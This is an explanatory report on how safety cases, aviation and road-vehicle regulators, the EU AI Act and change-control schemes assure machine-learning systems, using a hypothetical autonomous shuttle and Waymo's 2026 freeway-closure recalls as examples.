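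Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record that establishes a fact. An argument is the reason the evidence, if sound, supports the claim. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the case forms a tree.

### A safety case for the shuttle

The claim at the top might be that the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers on the mapped loop, in daylight, without snow or dense fog, at up to 25 km/h. A full case would need branches for the brakes, the doors, fire and much else. The branches for integrity, adversarial resilience and interpretability could look like this:

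| Branch | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | If the satellite position is more than 40 metres wrong, the shuttle stops using it within two seconds | The lidar map match and the roadside beacons do not depend on satellites, so together they outvote a false satellite position | 600 spoofing trials on a closed track, with every attack detected in time |
| Adversarial resilience | Fooling any one sensor cannot cause a serious collision | The shuttle brakes if either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, and its map holds the permanent signs | An analysis that assumes each sensor fails in turn, and an independent team's attack report |
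| Interpretability | After an unexpected manoeuvre, engineers can trace it to the detector, the planner or the monitor | The planner uses only the list of objects, and the shuttle records that list with the raw sensor data | 50 test drives that reviewers reconstructed from the recordings alone |

Six hundred trials without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that the shuttle misses fewer than one attack in 200, provided that real attacks resemble those in the trials. The calculation is the same as the one for miles without a death.

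The arguments need as much scrutiny as the evidence. If construction has changed the look of a street, the lidar no longer matches the map, and the beacons alone cannot override a false satellite position. The claim would then be false on that street, even though all 600 trials were genuine. The interpretability branch helps engineers correct faults that have already appeared, so it supports the claim that the shuttle will become safer more than the claim that it is safe on its first day.

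### Nimrod and the charge of confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case should have exposed the danger that leaking fuel could reach a very hot air pipe. BAE had presented the work as finished although about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. Most of those involved assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

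Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they would in a good hazard analysis. She also points out that there was very little empirical evidence that safety cases work.

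Supporters of safety cases have responded by building doubt into the format. A defeater is an explicit reason why part of the case might be wrong. It can attack any part of the tree, as these examples from the shuttle's resilience branch show:

- **The claim:** someone has made an object that neither the camera nor the lidar detects.
- **The evidence:** the attack team had only two weeks and no access to the weights.
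- **The argument:** the networks behind the two sensors have similar weaknesses, so fooling one may fool both.

The builders must answer each defeater or leave it in the case as an open doubt for the authority to see. This gives them the task Leveson recommends, but they also choose which doubts to write down. A team that already believes its shuttle is safe will tend to choose doubts it can answer.

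An independent assessor can raise doubts that the builders left out. But Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had signed off BAE's work without checking it properly. Assessors are useful only if they have enough time, access and expertise to challenge the builders, and a contract that doesn't penalise them for doing so.

UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, combines several of these remedies for autonomous products. It requires an independently assessed safety case and gives long lists of topics to address and pitfalls to avoid. It sets no minimum test mileage or maximum crash rate. The lists are probably its most useful feature, because they can cover problems that one team might not think of. For example, since the Cruise crash, any list for road vehicles can include a person trapped under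 the vehicle.

Leveson is right about the incentive, but it is not unique to safety cases, because someone who benefits from approval usually prepares the evidence, whatever its format. Boeing certified the 737 MAX under detailed aviation requirements, and its hazard assessment still relied on a convenient assumption about how quickly pilots would react. A safety case at least puts the assumptions in one place, where an assessor can challenge them.

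### EASA's levels and the W-shaped process

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people hand over to them. The scale applies to aviation, but a bus makes it easier to picture:

| Level | Division of work | Equivalent on a bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program sorts sensor logs overnight |
| 1 | The AI assists a person, who makes every decision | A display points out pedestrians to the driver (1A) or suggests a speed (1B) |
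| 2 | The AI decides and acts under a person's oversight | The bus steers and brakes itself while a driver watches and can override it |
| 3 | The AI operates with little or no human intervention | The shuttle drives alone, with a remote operator on call (3A) or nobody (3B) |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of a failure. For example, a display that guides a pilot down through fog is only Level 1, but a wrong indication could destroy the aircraft.

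For the learned component itself, EASA developed the W-shaped process in a joint project with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up working on autonomous flight. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the code, then up the right side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. A learned component exists in two versions, the one that comes out of training and the one that runs in the vehicle, so it needs a second V. For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, the steps would be:

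1. Derive the detector's requirements from those of the shuttle, including its operational design domain.
2. Turn these into requirements for the data, then collect, label and check the pictures.
3. Train the network and verify it on pictures that played no part in training. This is the middle peak of the W.
4. Convert the network to run on the shuttle's computer.
5. Verify the converted version, install it, and test it with the rest of the shuttle against the original requirements.

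The purpose of the W-shaped process is learning assurance, justified confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The process replaces the missing link from requirement to code with links from requirements to data and from data to a specific trained model. An auditor can follow these links and discover that nobody collected pictures of wheelchair users. But if nobody thought of carnival costumes in the first step, the team can complete all five steps perfectly without training or testing the detector on them.

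### The rules EASA has proposed

EASA is turning this guidance into law through a rulemaking task. Its *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, on subjects including aircraft design, drones, air traffic control and ground handling.

EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to the trade news site Unmanned Airspace, it applies to Levels 1 and 2 and to systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. A further proposal will adapt the general rules to each area of aviation. Ryan reports that this was still to come as of September 2026, so applicants could read EASA's proposed general requirements but not the final rules for a particular kind of aircraft.

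The draft concept paper of June 2026 goes further and covers Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two new ideas in the draft, one of which is delegated oversight, where a separate system replaces the absent human supervisor. This resembles a runtime monitor and raises the same question of whether the supervising system has independent information.

The other idea is credit for a net safety benefit. If an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument for this is that a strict requirement can keep a life-saving system out of aircraft. But the applicant would have to show the benefit before the system has much of a service record, and EASA would then require less evidence of safety. A simulation that overstates the benefit could therefore count as evidence of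 safety and also reduce the amount of evidence required.

EASA can approve individual systems through special conditions, which are extra requirements for features the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA reports that it already applies its concept papers to certification projects in this way. The British regulator, the CAA, has also adopted this approach. Its *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* explains that the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

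In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to formally approve its first AI systems by the end of that year. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named systems that warn of a runway overrun as the likely first application, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. No such approval appears to have been made public by early December 2026. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) reports that a runway-overrun system was certified in Europe in July. But manufacturers have built such systems for years without machine learning, so the certificate alone does not show that EASA has approved an AI system.

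### What ED-324 covers

ED-324, which SAE International publishes in America as ARP6983, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It allows only models that are trained by supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, and that stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for an assurance level above C.

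The standard introduces the machine learning constituent, which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. In the shuttle, that would be the detector plus the code that resizes each picture beforehand and turns the network's scores into a list of objects afterwards. Treating these as one unit matters because a fault in the resizing code can ruin the output of a perfect network. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must assess the software and hardware together to check whether the installed model is faithful to the trained one.

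The first issue of the standard does not cover information security or human factors, so a developer could follow all of it without considering a poisoned data set or a pilot who trusts the system too much. Separate groups are writing reports on both subjects, and EUROCAE lists these as drafts too.

The standard is still a draft. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The working group meets again on 7 December 2026, just over three weeks before the target publication date. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow by mid-2027, so the first applicants may have to apply without them.

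The shuttle's pedestrian detector would fall outside the standard even if the shuttle were an aircraft, because its failures are serious enough to require the equivalent of Level A. This limit is reasonable because nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough at Level A, and setting requirements without knowing that would be worse than having no standard.

### The FAA and Collins's cruise-level network

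EASA wants general objectives in place before it approves applications, while the FAA starts from applications and expects to generalise later. The FAA uses existing rules where it can and settles new questions in issue papers, each of which records an unusual certification problem and the agreed solution.

The cruise-altitude network from Collins Aerospace went through this process. Collins first wrote a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and operating conditions, the origin of the training data, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. Bezzecchi and two colleagues, one of whom (Darren Cofer) works for Collins, present this as a pathfinder for later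 projects. They describe an agreed means of compliance, which sets out what Collins has to show, rather than a certificate for a finished product.

Collins and the FAA deliberately chose an easy case. The function is only Level D. The network also replaces an existing algorithm that needs too much computing power, so engineers could in principle run the old algorithm on the ground to get the right answer for any test. The shuttle's builders have no older program that always recognises pedestrians, so they have to pay people to label pictures, and the labels will contain mistakes.

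The FAA has doubts about ED-324 because the standard concentrates on the development process more than on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the model and show that the deployed system meets them. For a network like Collins's, the requirements might be:

| Characteristic | Invented requirement for a cruise-altitude network |
|---|---|
| Precision | The network matches the old algorithm on 98 per cent of the modelling data |
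| Behaviour | It suggests only altitudes that the aircraft can reach at its present weight |
| Expected error | On new flights, its advice costs at most 0.5 per cent more fuel on average |
| Level of confidence | The tests support the fuel figure with 95 per cent confidence |
| Sensitivity | A 1 per cent change in weight never moves the advice by more than 2,000 feet |
| Data completeness | The data cover the full permitted range of weights, temperatures and winds |

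A good argument for the FAA's position is that training usually starts from random weights, so a team can follow the same documented process twice and get two networks that fail on different pictures. Evidence about the process cannot show which network is better. The standard's committee would answer that its approach is also based on performance, since SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning as meeting performance thresholds.

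Measurements of the finished model cannot expose poisoned data if the test pictures come from the same source, so someone still has to check the records of where the data came from. A properly run test with no mistakes on 10,000 pictures may be enough at Level D but falls far short at Level A, which is also why conventional aviation software relies so heavily on process evidence. An authority therefore needs both measurements and process evidence, and the FAA is right that the draft standard favours the kind that is easier to document.

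The disagreement is expensive for manufacturers, who may have to prepare two sets of evidence for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues want joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings under the existing EU-US safety agreement. They all work for companies that would benefit from this, but passengers would also benefit if the two authorities compared what each had missed.

### The UN rules on automated driving

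The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, as ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) records. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the rules took roughly ten years to finalise and rely on a safety case instead of a single performance figure. A manufacturer has to provide:

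- a safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures that keep the vehicle safe from design to retirement, which auditors inspect;
- a safety case showing that the vehicle can carry out the whole driving task safely;
- results from simulation, track tests and real roads, with proof that the simulator is credible;
- a recorder for safety-related data, and a system for monitoring and reporting performance in service.

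According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft regulation requires a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The standard is sensible but hard to measure, because even Waymo has no mileage figures for careful drivers. But a careful human would need an injury crash rate at least 82 per cent below the average to match Waymo's, so the company could plausibly use its crash record to argue that it meets the standard. The owner of a single shuttle has no such record and would have to rely on simulation and track tests.

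GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, includes minutes of the negotiations. In them, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The experts also considered whether to count animals as road users. Some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. Any fixed list of tests would raise many such questions. A safety case lets the manufacturer propose an answer, but two authorities may judge the same answer differently.

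The rules come in two versions, under two treaties. One version, the UN Regulation, belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Britain and Japan. An authority in one member country approves a vehicle type before sale, and the other members that apply the regulation accept the approval. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the requirements for an authority's competence would also apply to countries that merely receive approvals. Britain's representative replied that they would apply only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A town could therefore get a shuttle whose safety case nobody in its own country had assessed. GlobalAutoRegs also records that in October 2026 the European Commission proposed amendments to harmonise audits of safety management systems, which should make it safer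 to rely on another country's assessment.

No country applies the UN Regulation yet. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027, except in countries that opt out. It will cover buses of every size, so the shuttle's builders could apply for approval.

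The parallel Global Technical Regulation belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, Canada and China. That agreement does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals, and each country must write the rules into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that China was preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions, and that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment. Both countries supported the rules in Geneva, but that support does not bind manufacturers. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the regulations but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

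### Self-certification in the United States

An American manufacturer certifies that each of its own vehicles meets the federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves the design before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but do not include a general test of driving ability. If the shuttle has no steering wheel or pedals, its builders may need an exemption from standards written for vehicles with a driver, but they do not have to submit a safety case for the software.

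U.S. states decide whether driverless vehicles may use their roads. California requires permits, and it suspended Cruise's permits after a crash in San Francisco. Other states require much less.

Supporters of self-certification can point to Waymo, which built its good record under this system while Europe was still negotiating. A manufacturer also knows its vehicle better than any official does, and expects to pay heavily for a defect. But liability and recalls take effect only after someone has been hurt, and Cruise's passengers and neighbours could not have known beforehand that its cars could drag a person. The deterrent is also weak for a small operator, since a company that owns one shuttle can go bankrupt instead of paying.

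### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many that act as safety components of products. Article 15, the most relevant to integrity and adversarial resilience, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model fail.

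Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and limits, and any foreseeable circumstances that could create risks. The shuttle's instructions would need to warn the town that the detector is unreliable in dense fog, but would not need to explain why it missed a particular pedestrian. The Act also requires automatic logs and effective human oversight.

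Almost none of this applies directly to the shuttle or to an aircraft, because the Act groups both with products that already have their own approval systems. Instead, it amends the laws behind those systems. When the EU writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Article 108 makes this change for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 make it for road vehicles. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to Article 108. "Taking into account" leaves room for judgement, so the final vehicle rules could be weaker than Article 15, or more specific.

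The Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, and ERTICO lists the law as in force. Vehicles and aircraft will instead follow the dates in their own sectors' rules, which the EU has not yet written.

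### How firmly each regime demands the three properties

| Regime | Legal force in December 2026 | Integrity | Adversarial resilience | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance, applied to projects through special conditions | Detailed objectives for data and versions | Developers assess attacks and show that defences work | Explanations for users, engineers and investigators |
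| ED-324, first issue | Draft | Data quality, and a match between the trained and installed models | Attacks outside its scope | Human factors outside its scope |
| FAA | Agreed project by project | Complete data | Limited sensitivity to small changes in the input | People can understand or oversee decisions |
| UN vehicle rules | Regulations 155 and 156 in force, automated driving rules pending | Authentic updates | Risk assessment and tests of the protection | Recorded data for oversight |
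| US federal vehicle rules | In force | No specific approval | No specific approval | No specific approval |
| EU AI Act | Indirect for vehicles and aircraft | Data governance and protection against poisoning | Measures against inputs designed to cause errors | Users can interpret the output |

Integrity has the most definite test, at least for data and software. An inspector can compare the hash of the installed weights with the hash in the test report to see whether they match. But this check can't detect satellite spoofing, which can make the shuttle's computed position wrong by 60 metres even when every file is authentic.

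EASA, the UN and the AI Act all require work on adversarial attacks, but none sets a numerical level of resilience that the shuttle must reach. If the builders reported that a sticker hides the stop sign on one approach in 50, the authority would have no official figure to compare this with. It would have to judge from the safety case as a whole whether the map and the monitor make up for the weakness.

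The interpretability requirements are the easiest to satisfy formally. The FAA's principle is that people can understand *or* oversee the system's decisions, so a black box could meet it if people supervise the system. EASA asks for a level of explanation that is "fit for the safety and operational context", and the UN rules rely on recordings.

Once the UN Regulation applies, the shuttle's builders will have to defend all three branches of the safety case to an approval authority if they want to run it in a European town. In an American state that requires no permit, they could start carrying passengers without writing a safety case, unless the town or its insurer required one.

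## Keeping an approval valid when the system or its surroundings change

Suppose an authority approves the shuttle in March. In June the town allows delivery robots on its pavements, and the shuttle's detector mistakes some of them for pedestrians. In September someone starts selling a device that blinds lidars. By November the builders have released four software updates. The approval still rests on evidence about the software, streets and attackers as they were in March.

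Regulators have made the problem easier by starting with frozen models, whose weights change only when the manufacturer installs an update. EASA does not accept models that keep learning in service, and the first issue of ED-324 also excludes them, because a test result applies only to the weights that were tested. If a shuttle's detector learned as it drove, its weights would change and earlier test results would no longer apply. Shuttles on different routes would also come to behave differently, and people could deliberately teach them bad behaviour. A frozen model can still become outdated as its surroundings change. For example, a detector that mistakes delivery robots for people will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

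### Which evidence survives retraining

The shuttle's engineers add 10,000 pictures of delivery robots to their million training pictures and retrain the detector. Only 1 per cent of the data is new, but retraining changes the weights, so strictly speaking this is no longer the system the authority approved. Repeating every test would be safe but very expensive. Change-impact analysis reduces the work by following the links in the safety case from the changed part to every claim that depends on it.

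Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose sorting the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. For the shuttle, the result might be:

| Evidence | Status after retraining | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Braking tests on the track | Valid | The brakes have not changed |
| Proof that the planner brakes for any listed pedestrian within 12 metres | Valid | The planner has not changed |
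| Detector's error rate on 10,000 pictures | Invalid | It describes the old weights |
| Independent team's attack report | Uncertain | The new network may have new weaknesses |
| Accident-free kilometres in the town | Uncertain | They tested the old detector together with parts that remain |

The proof about the planner may assume, for example, that the detector places every pedestrian within half a metre of their true position. If the retrained detector is less accurate than this, the proof remains correct but no longer supports the claim that the shuttle stops in time. Zheng and colleagues therefore want engineers to record such assumptions at the boundary between components and give them version numbers that change whenever the model, its data or its operating conditions change.

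### How a small change spreads

A network uses the same weights for many different objects, so correcting one mistake can cause another. Suppose a very simple detector gives each shape the score

score = head − 0.75 × wheels,

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. A delivery robot with a round lamp on top gets 0.80 for "head" and 1 for "wheels". Its score is 0.05, a false alarm. A wheelchair user whose headrest hides part of her head gets 0.85 and 1, so her score is 0.10 and the detector finds her.

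Retraining on the robots raises the penalty for wheels from 0.75 to 0.90. The robot's score falls to −0.10, as the engineers wanted. The wheelchair user's score also falls, to −0.05, so the detector now misses her, even though none of the new pictures showed a wheelchair. The million old pictures would prevent this only if they included enough wheelchair users. Training on the new pictures alone would be even riskier, because networks can lose much of what they learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

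Regression testing means repeating old tests on a new version to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. As with a compressed network, an overall score is not enough. If the new detector corrects 40 old mistakes and makes 30 new ones, its score improves slightly. But if 20 of the new mistakes are among the 50 pictures of wheelchair users, the detector has become dangerous to them.

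The engineers should therefore look at every new mistake and set a limit for each group of people. They also need enough pictures of each group. If the detector makes no mistakes on 50 pictures of wheelchair users, its error rate for them could still be about 6 per cent.

### Safety cases that change with the system

A survey cited by Abeywickrama and colleagues found that safety-case maintenance was mostly manual, expensive and prone to error, and that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers repeat work they could have kept. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching a monitor to each claim that rests on an assumption about operation. If the assumption fails, or if confidence in the claim drops below a set level such as 0.95, the claim is reopened. Each claim also includes an estimate of the cost of new evidence, which helps engineers decide what to redo first.

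They have built part of this for an imaginary robot that inspects a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts when it passes a second. They used PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of outcomes such as an aborted mission. Whenever the PRISM specification or results change, a plug-in rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand, and the monitoring and update stages exist only as a design. They have shown that software can keep an argument consistent with its proofs, but they have not yet tried it on a system that changes in service.

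Faster verifiers make the approach more attractive, because engineers can repeat a proof after every update if it takes seconds. But automatic rewriting can also make an outdated safety case look current. In June, for example, a tool could renew every proof in the shuttle's case without anyone adding a claim about delivery robots.

### Monitoring and reporting duties

EASA divides safety assessment into an initial part, done during development, and a continuous part, which uses data and incidents from service. Under objective SA-02, developers decide which data to record for the continuous part. Under SA-03, they choose the measures, target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods used to check whether the design assumptions still hold.

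The shuttle's builders assumed that a pedestrian steps out dangerously late in one of every 10,000 encounters. If the shuttle has 20,000 encounters a month, they should expect two such cases. Suppose they set the alarm at seven cases a month. If their assumption is right and the cases are independent, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in 18 years. If the true rate is five times higher, the alarm has an 87 per cent chance of going off in any given month.

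An alarm does not always mean that the system needs retraining. EASA distinguishes between uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which suitable training data can reduce, and uncertainty caused by randomness in the data, such as sensor noise. More pictures of delivery robots would help a system that hasn't learned to recognize them, but more pictures would do little about a camera that produces grainy images at dusk.

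The UN rules on automated driving also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant occurrences. The working group's draft guidance from May 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, contains reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences". A proposal for that guidance would have manufacturers judge whether a performance problem poses an unreasonable risk by analysing its frequency and severity.

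Choosing what triggers a report or a recording is difficult. Two industry associations warned the group that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for storing data from heavy vehicles over several months, and an unreliable sign of a crash. City buses, for example, often brake hard. But if the shuttle recorded only collisions, its builders would learn nothing from near misses. The group also still plans to work out how to treat system updates and what thresholds to set for them.

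### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before they happen. Congress wrote this power into law in 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

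A similar plan for the shuttle could allow retraining on new pictures from the same loop, if the error rate does not rise for any group of people. It would not cover a new road or a higher speed, because these change the operational design domain.

Such a plan needs carefully chosen tests. Suppose each monthly version may be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before. After a year, the detector could be 1.2 points worse than the one the authority approved, although every update passed. The builders should therefore also compare each version with the original. Chance adds up as well. If a test wrongly passes a worse version one time in twenty, and the builders submit twelve worse versions, the probability that at least one gets through is

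1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent.

The FDA's method works best when everyone can say beforehand what a good update should achieve. It protects less against failures that nobody thought to test for.

### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

In 2026, Waymo had to correct the same kind of failure more than once. Waymo described the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), its report to the federal vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the autumn figures.

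| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
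| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars |

Waymo said the spring entries happened because the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better perception would not fix the second problem, because a car can recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid another hazard.

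Two other Waymo recalls involved similar difficulty deciding when to stop and go. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the other recall, which followed a collision at an intersection. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

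The June update changed the car's priorities as well as its recognition of construction zones. This is a good reason to run wide regression tests, because giving more weight to cones could affect how a car responds to a stalled lorry or a police vehicle. On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Nothing published so far connects this incident to the June update.

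People inside and outside the company noticed the failures. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the day after the five Phoenix entries of 19 April and again the day after the seven in the Bay Area. But it did not discuss the first entry, on 11 April, until nine days later, when there had already been five more. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. In November, a video of the car and the highway patrol circulated widely before the state's decision became public.

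Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed the problem in advance, because they exclude freeways and the company reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closures. The failures also came in groups. Seven cars made a similar mistake on one day in May, and three entered the same closure on 5 November. Because the cars share their software, one badly marked closure can cause all of them to make the same mistake.

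### How Waymo and the regulators checked the corrections

According to Waymo's recall report, the June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, slow the car when it might be in one, and let remote staff help more. The report contains no test results and no standard that the software had to meet. Waymo began to return to freeways nine days after it started installing the update, and American law did not require it to get approval first. The entries in October and November showed that the update was not sufficient.

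The school-bus correction that Waymo issued in late 2025 also appears to have fallen short. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has barred Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways until the company demonstrates effective corrections, calling its freeway operations an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, and by late November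 it had not finished a software fix for the closed lanes.

Keeping cars off freeways is a sound temporary measure, because the company then needs no evidence about how its cars behave there. It works well because freeways are mapped, so the cars can avoid them. Waymo took a similar step for flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop on these roads, and describes the interim remedy as tighter weather limits and updated maps. These measures are less reliable, because a flood can appear on a road that was dry when the car set off.

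To return to the freeways, Waymo could test the new software with trained specialists behind the wheel, as it still does. If California accepted at most one wrong entry per 1,000 closures, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 different closures without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that it met that limit. The closures would have to differ because sending 3,000 cars past the same row of cones would show little about how the software handles other closures.
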